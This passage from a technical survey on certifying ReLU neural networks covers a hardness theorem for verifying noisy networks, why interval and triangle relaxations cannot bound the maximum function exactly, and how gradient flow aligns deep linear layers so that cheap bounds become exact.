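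With an unlimited number of constraints, noise no longer helps, unless NP-complete problems have randomized algorithms that never err and run in expected polynomial time. These problems are hard even when all their numbers are small and imprecise, so noise in the later digits does not remove the difficulty. Röglin and Teng (2009), in *Smoothed Analysis of Multiobjective Optimization*, later strengthened Beier and Vöcking's characterization. The networks that encode 3-SAT formulas also have simple coefficients, such as 1, 1/3 and 2/3, which suggests that their hardness does not come from precise numbers either.

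### A theorem about noisy networks

BPP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a randomized algorithm can answer in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer can make the error probability arbitrarily small. Most complexity theorists believe that BPP does not contain NP.

In Soltanalian's noise model, each weight or bias $q$ becomes $q + \sigma Z$, with a fresh standard Gaussian $Z$ for every parameter. The model then rounds the result to $B$ binary digits after the point and clips it to the range from −2 to 2, so that an exact verifier receives ordinary fractions. The noise doesn't change the input box or the threshold, and it adds no connections between neurons.

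In the theorem, $\sigma = 2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005. Suppose some verifier always answers correctly, and its expected running time on the noisy version of every base network with $2^{-B} \le \sigma$ is polynomial in the network's size, $B$ and $1/\sigma$. Then every problem in NP is in BPP. This holds even if the base networks have one hidden layer, at most three inputs per hidden neuron, and coefficients between −1 and 1.

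The proof first needs a larger gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, because a network for $m$ clauses has up to $14m + 4$ noisy parameters, and their combined effect can easily exceed a gap of 1/3. Soltanalian gets the larger gap from a theorem of Håstad. A random assignment makes 7/8 of the clauses true on average, and Håstad proved that it is hard to do noticeably better, even for satisfiable formulas. In particular, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false.

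The maximum of the noiseless network is $(m-u)/3$, where $u$ is the smallest possible number of false clauses. This maximum equals $20m/60$ for the satisfiable formulas and is at most $18m/60$ for the others, so a threshold of $19m/60$ leaves a margin of $m/60$ on either side.

The next step bounds how far the noise can move the output. If parameter $q$ changes by $\Delta_q$, the noisy network $\tilde g$ satisfies

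$$\max_x |\tilde g(x) - g(x)| \;\le\; \sum_q c_q\,|\Delta_q|,$$

where $c_q$ limits the influence of each parameter. For the weights and biases of hidden neurons, $c_q = 2$. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so such a change moves the input of a neuron by at most $|\Delta_q|$. The ReLU cannot enlarge the move, and clipping keeps the neuron's output weight at 2 or below in size. The output weights have influences of 1/2 or 2/3, which are the largest values that the corresponding neurons can take, and the output bias has an influence of 1. All the influences together come to at most $23m$.

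A standard Gaussian has an average absolute value of about 0.8, so the right-hand side has an expected value of at most $0.8 \times 2^{-11} \times 23m$, or about $0.009m$. The margin is about $0.017m$. The right-hand side is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is rarely far from its expected value. A concentration inequality for Gaussian variables shows that it reaches the margin with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$. So with probability at least $1 - e^{-m/8}$, the noisy network is safe exactly when the base network is. Soltanalian joins 64 copies of each formula, with separate variables, to guarantee that $m \ge 64$ and that the probability of failure is below 0.0004.

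A fast verifier for noisy networks would give a randomized algorithm for 3-SAT. The algorithm converts the formula by Håstad's method, builds the network, adds random noise to its weights, and runs the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. The verifier runs out of time with probability at most 1/100, and imperfect simulation of Gaussian noise adds at most another 1/100. Including the small chance that the noise changes the answer, the total error probability is far below 1/3.

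Other hard problems would work equally well. Soltanalian mentions networks that compute the weight of a cut in a graph, because even approximating the largest cut is hard. Froese and colleagues used similar networks.

### One contradiction or many

The noise level in the theorem can stay fixed because the margin grows with the network. Soltanalian illustrated this by joining $q$ blocks, each a copy of one of the two eight-clause networks with its own inputs. In one family, every block encodes the contradictory formula, and the margin is $q/6$. In the other, only one block does, so the margin stays at $1/6$ for any $q$.

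For both families, Soltanalian estimated the noise level at which the sensitivity inequality still guarantees the answer in half of all random draws. With contradictions in every block, this level fell only slightly, from 0.00115 for one block to 0.00113 for 128. With a single contradiction, it fell from 0.00115 to 0.0000085, almost exactly in proportion to $1/q$.

These figures are pessimistic because the inequality assumes that every change pushes the output in the same direction. Soltanalian also computed the exact maxima of noisy blocks by checking all 8,436 candidate points in each block. At a noise level of 0.042, more than 80 times the level in the theorem, a single block kept the right answer about 70% of the time, and 128 blocks together kept it 99% of the time. At 0.063, the noise shifted the maxima systematically to one side, so adding blocks no longer brought the rate close to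 100%.

The networks with a single contradiction fit the original hope best, since noise of any fixed size may eventually obscure their answer. But even they give no polynomial guarantee, because polynomial smoothed complexity allows the running time to grow with $1/\sigma$. By the same inequality, ordinary 3-SAT networks, whose gap is only 1/3, almost always keep their answer under noise of size $1/(200m)$. A verifier whose expected time was polynomial in the network's size, $B$ and $1/\sigma$ would therefore decide 3-SAT without Håstad's theorem, which Soltanalian needs only to keep the noise at a constant level. In this respect the networks resemble the integer programs with many constraints, and not the bad inputs for the simplex method.

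### From running time to certificates

Soltanalian's theorem limits how fast a verifier can run. It does not address the possibility that most noisy safe networks have short certificates that are hard to find. But its proof, combined with standard results on interactive proofs, leads to the following inference against that possibility.

An Arthur–Merlin protocol is an exchange of two messages. Arthur, who can perform only polynomial-time computations, tosses coins and shows Merlin the results. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power but may lie, replies with a supposed proof, which Arthur checks. A question belongs to the class AM if Merlin can convince Arthur with probability at least 2/3 when the answer is yes and at most 1/3 when the answer is no.

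Suppose that, for every safe base network, at least 1% of the noisy copies had certificates of some polynomial length. Merlin could then prove to Arthur that a 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable:

1. Arthur converts the formula by Håstad's method and builds the network.
2. He draws the noise 200 times and sends Merlin the 200 noisy networks.
3. Merlin chooses one of them and returns a certificate that its output never exceeds $19m/60$.
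4. Arthur checks the certificate.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the probability that at least one of the 200 networks has a short certificate is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. If the formula is satisfiable, a noisy network almost always exceeds the threshold somewhere, in which case it has no valid certificate of safety. The probability that noise makes at least one of the 200 networks safe is at most $200e^{-8}$, or about 7%. Arthur can simulate the Gaussian noise accurately enough to leave both probabilities almost unchanged.

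Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, so this protocol would put all of coNP in AM. *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2002) recalls a theorem of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with NP and coNP, and few complexity theorists expect this collapse. The paper also notes that AM equals NP under plausible assumptions about circuits, in which case coNP could be in AM only if NP equalled coNP.

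So unless coNP is in AM, for any polynomial limit on certificate length and any efficient checker, there is a safe base network for which more than 99% of noisy copies have no certificate within the limit. Nearly all of those copies are still safe. Adding the same final ReLU as before, noiseless and with threshold $19m/60$, turns the safe copies into networks that compute the zero function on the box.

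An engineer might prefer a guarantee for every network within a range of weights, so that the particular draw of noise doesn't matter. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that this question is even harder in the worst case. Deciding whether some choice of weights and input causes a violation is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, even if every weight may vary only slightly. The problem remains this hard without ReLUs, because the unknown weights of successive layers multiply one another. With fixed weights, verifying a network without ReLUs takes polynomial time.

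### What the noise model leaves out

The theorem concerns worst-case base networks, so it does not rule out fast verification of networks with a fixed number of inputs, monotone behaviour, special architectures, few unstable ReLUs, or wide margins that result from training. It also does not cover fully random weights, since noise of $2^{-11}$ is tiny compared with a weight of 1/3.

All $4m$ ReLUs in the hard networks are unstable, because over the input box the input to each literal unit ranges from −1/2 to 1/2 and the input to each overflow unit ranges from −1/3 to 2/3. The noise almost never makes any of them stable.

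Even so, a wider margin would allow short certificates. Each clause contributes at most 1/3 to the noiseless output, and a checker can quickly confirm the corresponding bound for a noisy clause because each clause involves only four ReLUs. These bounds almost always sum to less than $0.35m$, so nearly every noisy network in this family has a short certificate that its output stays below $0.35m$. Some of the same networks probably have no short certificate for a threshold of $19m/60$, which is only about a tenth lower.

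Independent noise may also be a poor model of training. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black et al., 2025) raises a similar objection to smoothed analysis as an explanation of the simplex method. In most practical linear programs, less than 0.1% of the coefficients are nonzero, but Gaussian noise makes all of them nonzero. If the noise changes only the nonzero coefficients, one well-known pivot rule still takes exponentially many steps on a classic bad example. Soltanalian's noise already keeps missing connections at zero, so this part of the objection does not apply to the hardness theorem.

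Bach and colleagues' objection to assuming independence matters for trained networks. They cite a practical linear program with an inequality whose coefficients look random. Changing these coefficients independently by as little as 0.1% makes the original solution violate the inequality by 150% on average, so the coefficients are probably related in ways a reader can't see. Gradient descent could create similar relations among weights, since each step adjusts all of them together to reduce the same error. The random starting weights then may not act like independent noise on the final ones, and training could preserve both the coincidences that make a network hard and the regularities that would make a proof short.

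## The larger of two numbers: a simple function that cheap bounds cannot capture exactly

The zero networks are hard to certify because their weights encode a hard formula. Cheap methods can also fail on a network that encodes nothing and has a single ReLU:

$$\max(x, y) = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x).$$

If $y$ is smaller than $x$, the ReLU outputs 0 and the network outputs $x$. Otherwise the ReLU adds $y - x$ and the network outputs $y$. The function has a very short description, and every weight is 1 or −1. Suppose we want to certify that the output is at most 1 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1.

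### Bounds of 2, 3/2 and 1

Interval bound propagation bounds $y - x$ between −1 and 1, so it bounds the ReLU's output between 0 and 1. Adding $x$, which is at most 1, gives an upper bound of 2. The sum could reach 2 only if $x$ were 1 outside the ReLU and 0 inside it.

The triangle relaxation does better. For an input $s$ between −1 and 1, it gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) \le (s+1)/2$, so the output is at most

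$$x + \frac{y - x + 1}{2} = \frac{x + y + 1}{2} \le \frac32.$$

The worst point is $x = y = 1$, where the ReLU really outputs 0 but the triangle allows 1/2.

Splitting the ReLU into two cases gives the exact answer. If the ReLU is off, the output is $x$, and if it is on, the output is $x + (y - x) = y$. Both are at most 1, so the certificate is a tree with two leaves.

A verifier could instead cut the square into smaller boxes. On a square of side $\varepsilon$ in the top corner, the triangle bound is $1 + \varepsilon/2$. With squares of side 0.02, the verifier can therefore prove that the output is at most 1.01, but no finite number of boxes is enough to prove that it is at most 1. Splitting on the ReLU does prove this because it cuts the square along the diagonal, where the function bends.

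The order of splits matters when there are more than two numbers. A network can find the largest of $d$ numbers by comparing the first two, then comparing the result with the third, and so on, which takes $d - 1$ ReLUs. If the verifier splits the last comparison first, the case where the last number is larger ends immediately, because the output is that number. The other case is the same problem with $d - 1$ numbers, so continuing in this order gives a tree with $d$ leaves. If the verifier instead splits the comparisons in the order the network makes them, no branch can end before the last comparison, so the tree has $2^{d-1}$ leaves. For ten numbers, that is 512 leaves instead of 10.

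### Other networks for the same function

The bound of 3/2 applies to one network, but many others also compute the maximum. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no finite ReLU network that computes $\max(x, y)$ has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs. The triangle is one of the single-neuron relaxations, which constrain each ReLU's output using only that ReLU's own input. It is the tightest of them, so the result holds for the others too.

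The proof zooms in on a tiny part of the diagonal $x = y$. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces, so somewhere on the diagonal there is a small square in which every ReLU is always on, always off, or switches exactly at $x = y$. Baader and colleagues show how to simplify the network there without loosening its triangle bounds. ReLUs that never switch are linear. The others all switch at the same place, so any weighted sum of them equals a linear term plus a multiple of $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$. A ReLU applied to such a sum simplifies in the same way. Repeating this layer by layer reduces the network, however deep, to

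$$b + w_1 x + w_2 y + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y - x).$$

This equals the maximum only if $b = w_2 = 0$ and $w_1 = \alpha = 1$, which is the network we started with. That network's bound on a square of side $\varepsilon$ around the diagonal is too high by $\varepsilon/2$, and the more complicated network's bound cannot be lower.

The maximum is convex, piecewise linear and monotone, meaning that it never falls when an input rises. So single-neuron relaxations cannot give exact bounds for every function of two or more inputs with these three properties. They can for some, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y)$, for which even interval bounds are exact. With only one input, every monotone piecewise linear function can be computed by a network whose interval bounds are exact, and every convex piecewise linear function by a network whose triangle bounds are exact.

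Baader and colleagues find the failure surprising because a monotone function is largest at the top corner of a box, so evaluating it once at $(1, 1)$ gives the exact bound. But a checker would still need proof that the network is monotone, and the signs of the weights are not enough to prove this, since $x$ has weight −1 inside the ReLU. The proof again has two cases, because the output has slope 1 in $x$ when the ReLU is off and slope 0 when it is on.

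The theorem would be false if it asked for exact bounds on only one box. On the unit square, the network

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)\big)$$

also computes the maximum, and interval bounds correctly place its output between 0 and 1. The extra ReLU cuts off everything above 1. But if both inputs lie between 0 and 1/2, the interval bounds are still 0 and 1, although the output never exceeds 1/2. Whoever builds this network has to know the answer for one box and write it into the weights.

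### Relaxing several neurons together

Relaxations that consider several neurons jointly can do more. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use one that relates a ReLU's output to everything entering its layer. Write $z$ for the output of $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$. On the unit square, the tightest such description is

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge y - x, \qquad z \le y, \qquad z \le 1 - x.$$

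The last inequality gives $x + z \le 1$. The triangle describes $z$ in terms of $y - x$ alone, so it cannot include this inequality. The method also gives exact bounds for the largest of $d$ numbers, one comparison at a time. An older joint relaxation, k-ReLU, groups only unstable ReLUs. There is just one here, so its bound stays at 3/2.

This certificate has no case tree, but it still needs a justification for $z \le 1 - x$. The inequality becomes $0 \le 1 - x$ when the ReLU is off and $y - x \le 1 - x$ when it is on. A rule of the proof system, rather than the tree, now handles these two cases.

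Joint relaxations also have limits. Mao and colleagues give a small network on which even the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation gives an inexact bound. The first layer maps a square to pairs $(u_1, u_2)$ that fill a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, plus two spikes along the axes that end at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is at least 1 at all of these points. The relaxation replaces these points with a convex set, and any convex set that contains the tips of both spikes also contains their midpoint $(1,1)$, where the value is 0. Its lower bound is therefore at most 0. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

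Mao and colleagues prove that relaxing any fixed fraction of the layers together, short of all of them, can still leave an arbitrarily large error on some networks. Their proof adds layers that pass their input on unchanged, until the relaxation can no longer cover both halves of the original network at once. Relaxing all the layers together is exact, but it amounts to solving the whole problem.

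They also prove that any network can be rewritten so that the layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on a given set of inputs. The rewriting clips the output to its true range, which must already be known. On a single box, the same clipping makes interval bounds exact, as the clipped network above shows. Joint relaxations are more useful inside branch and bound, where a branch can sometimes end while some of its ReLUs are still unstable. With Mao and colleagues' stopping rules, the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases in the worst branching order than a single-neuron one, and on one family of networks it needs exponentially fewer than a popular single-neuron method.

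### Nearly exact bounds and what they cost

The impossibility proof for the maximum shows an error only on a tiny square, whose size depends on the network. It does not rule out networks whose error is small everywhere. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that such networks exist for every continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any tolerance $\delta > 0$, some ReLU network has interval bounds within $\delta$ of the true minimum and maximum of $f$ on every box.

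Their construction cuts $f$ into horizontal slices of height $\delta/2$ and builds a small network for each slice, clipped so that its error cannot exceed the height of the slice. On any box, at most two slices add to the error at each end of the range.

Slicing also gives a small network for the maximum:

$$n(x, y) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=0}^{49} \min\big(1,\; s_k(x) + s_k(y)\big).$$

Here $s_k(t)$ is $50t - k$ clipped to lie between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of the slice from $k/50$ to $(k+1)/50$ that lies below $t$. Each slice takes five ReLUs, two for each $s_k$ and one for the minimum, for a total of 250. The output differs from $\max(x, y)$ only if both inputs fall in the same slice, and then by at most 0.01. No term decreases when $x$ or $y$ increases, and the terms are combined with positive weights, so the interval bounds on any box are exactly the outputs at the corners where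 both inputs are smallest and where both are largest.

Nobody knows a construction this small for functions in general. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions, but its construction, like the original, covers the input space with a grid. If $f$ changes as slowly as the maximum does and the tolerance is 0.01, the grid in the original proof needs 200 steps per input, or about $10^{23}$ cells for ten inputs.

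Wang and colleagues also proved that no efficient construction can work for every function unless P equals NP, even when given a network that already computes the function. They encode a logic formula in a network with outputs between 0 and 1, so that the largest output is above $1/2 + \delta$ if the formula is satisfiable and at most $1/2 - \delta$ if it is not. Efficiently converting this network into one with nearly exact interval bounds would then give an efficient test for satisfiability, because computing the bounds is fast. The result holds for every $\delta$ below 1/2. At $\delta = 1/2$ the task is trivial, because 1/2 can always serve as both bounds.

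Even when a nearly exact network is available, its bounds apply only to that network. Baader, Mirman and Vechev illustrate their construction with $-x^3 + 3x$ and a tolerance of 8/5. For inputs between −1 and 1, the upper bound for their network is 6/5, although the original function reaches 2. Transferring a bound to a given network requires a proof of how closely the two networks agree, and that proof may be the hard part.

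Whether interval bounds can be exact also depends on the arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that compute with floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers computers use. It proves that for any function with rounded outputs, including the maximum, and for inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network has interval bounds that are exact on every box. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because there are only finitely many floating-point numbers and one cannot zoom in forever. Similarly, if the inputs to the network $n$ are restricted to multiples of 1/50, every $s_k$ is 0 or 1 and $n$ equals the maximum exactly.

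### Three points on a line

A tolerance is harmless when a property holds by more than the tolerance, but a classifier's margin can be too small for that. Suppose a network must give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so the classification could be robust at every radius $r$ below 1. The function $1 - |x|$, written as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, achieves this. Around 0, interval bounds allow both ReLUs to equal $r$ at once, so they give a lower bound of $1 - 2r$ and prove robustness only for $r$ below 1/2.

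In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that no ReLU network lets interval bounds certify all three points at every radius below 1. The output of such a network would have to change sign at −1 and at 1, so it would be zero at both. The paper shows that whenever a network takes the same value at two points on a line, the interval bounds computed over some interval strictly between them include that value. Here, the bounds would include zero on an interval where the output should be positive.

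Depth also matters. Suppose the labels alternate along the line and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at the points. Mirman and colleagues show that the bounds then cannot certify a network with one hidden layer, however wide, at radius $\alpha$ once there are $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points. For a radius of 1/2, that is nine points.

The triangle relaxation handles the three points. It bounds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ by $(x + r)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ by $(r - x)/2$. These bounds add up to $r$, so the lower bound is $1 - r$, which is exact.

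### A proof is short in a particular system

Certificates based on the Lipschitz constant depend on the representation in a similar way. They certify that a classification is robust at radius $\varepsilon$ if the winning class leads by more than $\varepsilon$ times the constant. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) proves that for every decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some function with the same boundary makes this test exact. ReLU networks cannot always represent that function because they are piecewise linear. Near a corner of the boundary, the points at distance $\varepsilon$ form an arc, but the region the test certifies for such a network has straight edges.

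Whether the maximum has a short exact proof depends on the proof system. Single-neuron relaxations alone cannot give exact bounds on every box for any network that computes the maximum, but with one split, two cases are enough for an exact proof. The definition of a certificate allows any efficient checker, so the two-case proof counts and the maximum is easy to certify. Any claim that simple networks have or lack short proofs has to name the proof system. When interval bounds or the triangle relaxation fail on a trained network, the reason may only be that the proof needs a few splits.

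## Deep linear networks: when training makes cheap bounds exact

In one well-studied family of networks, ordinary training pushes the cheapest bounds towards exactness. A deep linear network has several weight matrices but no ReLUs:

$$f(x) = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1 x.$$

The product of a deep linear network's weight matrices is itself a matrix, so a single layer could compute the same function. Training is still complicated because the layers multiply one another, but researchers can analyse it, so they use these networks as a model. Deep linear networks are the strongest case for the argument from simplicity, because a theorem shows that training simplifies their weights in a way that makes both the norm-product bound and interval bounds exact.

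### What gradient flow does to the layers

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, study networks with a single output, whose sign gives the predicted class. They assume that the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear function is positive on every example of one class and negative on every example of the other. The loss must fall strictly towards zero as an example moves further onto its correct side and grow without limit in the other direction, as the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$ does. The gradient must not be zero at the start, and the starting loss must be no higher than that of a network that always outputs 0. Without this last condition, training can fail. For example, two layers with one weight each, starting at 1 and −1, can keep opposite signs forever, so their product never becomes positive.

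Under these assumptions, gradient flow drives the training loss to zero and the weights of every layer to infinity. Each matrix, divided by its overall size, approaches a rank-one matrix $u_k v_k^\top$, where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are vectors of length 1. A rank-one layer responds only to the part of its input along $v_k$, and its output always lies along $u_k$. Neighbouring layers also align, meaning that each layer's output direction approaches the next layer's input direction, up to sign. Ji and Telgarsky proved the same for gradient descent with the logistic loss, provided the steps shrink suitably as the weights grow.

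The proof relies on a quantity that gradient flow never changes:

$$W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1} - W_k W_k^\top.$$

With one weight per layer, this difference is $w_2^2 - w_1^2$. If the difference is zero at the start, neighbouring layers have the same nonzero singular values (stretching factors) and matching directions. The last layer is a single row, which has rank one, so every layer has rank one. If the difference is not zero, it stays fixed while the weights grow, so it shrinks relative to them.

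*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, shows that layers can start aligned, with matching directions, and lose that alignment during training. They stay aligned if their singular values also match, which makes the difference above equal to zero.

### Why alignment makes the bounds exact

Suppose that training has reached the limit, so that $W_k = s_k u_k v_k^\top$ and $v_{k+1} = u_k$. In the product of all layers, every inner factor $v_{k+1}^\top u_k$ equals 1, which leaves

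$$W_L \cdots W_1 = s_L \cdots s_1\, u_L v_1^\top.$$

The spectral norm of this matrix is $s_L \cdots s_1$, the product of the layers' spectral norms. The norm-product bound therefore equals the true Lipschitz constant.

If every input coordinate varies by up to $\varepsilon$ around some centre, the exact output range has a radius, or half-width, of $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the entries of $|W_L \cdots W_1|$, where the bars replace each entry by its absolute value. Interval bound propagation takes absolute values one layer at a time, so it uses $|W_L| \cdots |W_1|$. For aligned layers of rank one, the inner factors become $|u_k|^\top |u_k|$, which is the sum of the squares of the entries of $u_k$. That sum is still 1, so the interval bounds are exact.

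Here is an example with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & 1.8 \\ -3.2 & -2.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have rank one and spectral norm 5, and their product is $(20, 15)$, which has norm 25. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the hidden values lie within ±4.2 and ±5.6, so the interval bound on the output is $3 \times 4.2 + 4 \times 5.6 = 35$. The true maximum is $20 + 15$, also 35.

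If $W_2$ is instead $(4, 3)$, which has the same norm, the layers no longer align and the network outputs 0 on every input. The norm-product bound on the Lipschitz constant is still 25, and the interval bound on the output is 33.6. Both bounds can therefore be useless when the layers have low rank but are not aligned.

Interval bounds do not account for cancellation between paths through the network. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that interval bounds for two linear layers are exact on every box if and only if no cancellation occurs. For each input and output, all nonzero products of weights along the paths between them must have the same sign. If a network with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs meets this condition and has no zero weights or zero entries in its overall matrix, the signs in one row and one column of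 that matrix determine all the others. For $d = 10$, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely.

Alignment without rank one does not make interval bounds exact either. Mao and colleagues analysed a linear network that compresses its input to $k$ numbers and then reconstructs it, leaving every point of a random $k$-dimensional subspace unchanged. Its two layers align perfectly, and the norm-product bound equals the true value, 1. But when the input has many more than $k$ dimensions, the interval and exact radii are about $2k/\pi$ and $\sqrt{2k/\pi}$ times the input radius. For $k = 100$, these factors are about 64 and 8. This problem does not arise in Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, because their networks have a single output, which forces the rank down to one.

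### Random layers for comparison

Random weights produce a great deal of cancellation. Take two linear layers with independent standard Gaussian weights and $m$ hidden neurons. Each entry of their product is a sum of $m$ terms with random signs, and its average absolute value is about $\sqrt{2m/\pi}$. The interval method adds the absolute values of the terms, each $2/\pi$ on average, for a total of $2m/\pi$. The interval is too wide by the ratio of these two numbers,

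$$\sqrt{2m/\pi} \approx 0.8\sqrt{m},$$

which is about 25 for $m = 1000$.

Mao and colleagues proved that the excess grows at least exponentially with the number of layers. For ten layers of width 1000, their result gives intervals at least ten million times too wide. Rescaling the initial weights doesn't change the excess, because it changes the exact and interval radii by the same factor. In a wide two-layer ReLU network, about half the hidden neurons are off near a given input, which reduces the excess by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$.

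A method can exploit the cancellation without yielding a proof. *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training* (Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues, 2019) derives bounds for random two-layer ReLU blocks that are much narrower than interval bounds, and the advantage grows with the number of hidden neurons. These bounds are valid on average over the random weights, under an assumption about how far the output strays from its mean, so they do not certify any particular network.

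### Tightness in trained ReLU networks

Mao and colleagues define propagation tightness as the exact radius of the output range divided by the interval radius, so interval bounds are exact at a tightness of 1 and 100 times too wide at 0.01. The exact radius is hard to compute for ReLU networks, so they measured tightness within a box around each input, with the box small enough that no ReLU switches on or off inside it. For a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this local value differed from the true one by at most 0.5% at radii up to the training radius, and by 2.2% at twice that radius.

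Some engineers train networks to have good interval bounds. In each step, they compute the worst outputs the intervals allow and adjust the weights to reduce the loss on those outputs. For deep linear networks, Mao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a small gradient step on the extra loss caused by the intervals cannot lower tightness. The main condition is that a change in the weights affects the exact radius proportionally much less than the interval radius.

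They then compared training methods on a four-layer convolutional ReLU network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. PGD searches for adversarial examples and trains on them, without computing bounds. COLT is designed for certification but uses no interval bounds. IBP-R adds interval bounds as a mild penalty, SABR applies them to a small part of the input box, and IBP applies them to the whole box. The radius is the largest change allowed in each colour value, where values range from 0 to 1.

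| Training method | Tightness, radius 2/255 | Accuracy, radius 2/255 | Tightness, radius 8/255 | Accuracy, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 0.057 | 51.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 0.124 | 51.4% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 0.950 | 48.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 0.977 | 42.2% |

At the larger radius, interval training makes the bounds nearly exact, but the network misclassifies more than half of the test images. After PGD training at the smaller radius, the intervals are about a thousand times too wide.

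PGD trains on adversarial examples, so it differs somewhat from ordinary training. But Mao and colleagues also ran it on a three-layer network at radii from 0.05 down to 0.00001, and at the smallest radius the adversarial examples are almost identical to the original images. Tightness hardly changed across this range. Ordinary training therefore seems to tighten interval bounds very little in these networks, unlike in the linear networks the theorem covers.

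Width and depth also affect the result of interval training. Mao and colleagues trained networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. Tightness fell as depth increased from three layers to seven, then rose as it increased to 13. The share of training images that interval bounds could certify peaked at seven layers. In a fully connected network for MNIST, widening the six hidden layers from 100 to 400 neurons lowered tightness from 0.871 to 0.803 but raised the share of certified images from 68% to 80%. The slightly looser bounds certified more images because the wider network fitted the task better.

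With a stronger verifier, high tightness is even less necessary. In the CIFAR-10 comparison at radius 2/255, branch and bound certified 51.3% of test images for the IBP network and 57.7% for the SABR network, whose tightness was far lower. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) extended the measurements to newer methods and found that, at small radii, networks with lower tightness consistently had more certifiable images, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At larger radii the relation was less clear, and tightness was much higher overall. All the leading methods of this kind still use interval bounds, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), but they no longer try to make the bounds exact.

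### What a proof gains from alignment

Linear networks are easy to verify with or without alignment. A checker can multiply out the matrices in polynomial time and compute the exact output range on any box. This also works for random weights and for the misaligned example above, where the product is $(0, 0)$ and the network always outputs zero. Training tightens two particular bounds, but a checker can find the exact range without them.

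The same observation limits what we can conclude from low tightness in ReLU networks. Inside a box where no ReLU switches, the network is linear plus a constant. A checker can confirm layer by layer that none switches, since the input to each ReLU is an explicit linear function of $x$ as long as no earlier ReLU switches. It can then multiply out the active parts of the matrices. So a short exact proof exists on such a box even when a tightness of 0.001 rules out a useful interval proof.

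### What remains of the random start

The bounds are also exact only in the limit. Ji and Telgarsky proved that, throughout gradient flow, the squares of a layer's singular values, excluding the largest, add up to at most a constant $D$ that depends only on the initial weights. With ordinary initial weights, $D$ can be large.

Suppose a two-layer linear network has 1000 inputs and 1000 hidden neurons, and its weights start out random with variance 1/1000. The squared singular values of the first layer then add up to about 1000 at the start. By the conservation law, $W_1 W_1^\top$ can change only through the rank-one matrix $W_2^\top W_2$, so nearly all of this initial sum remains however long training lasts. For one direction to account for 99% of the total, its singular value would have to reach about 315. If the examples have length at most 1 and the best linear separator has a margin of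 0.1, the training loss at that point would be about $e^{-9900}$, which is too small for ordinary floating-point numbers to represent.

At any realistic stopping time, the first layer is therefore a rank-one matrix plus a remainder from the random initialization. This remainder is structureless noise, meaning small parts of the weights that follow no known pattern and that a proof has to bound in the worst case. Each entry has an absolute value of only about 0.03, but the interval method adds up a million of these values.

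Smaller initial weights leave a smaller remainder. A penalty on the squared weights also helps, because under gradient flow it shrinks the otherwise conserved difference exponentially. Consistent with this, Yunis et al. (2024), in *Rank Minimization, Alignment and Weight Decay in Neural Networks*, observed that such a penalty promoted both low rank and alignment in practical image, speech and language networks.

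### Alignment in networks with ReLUs

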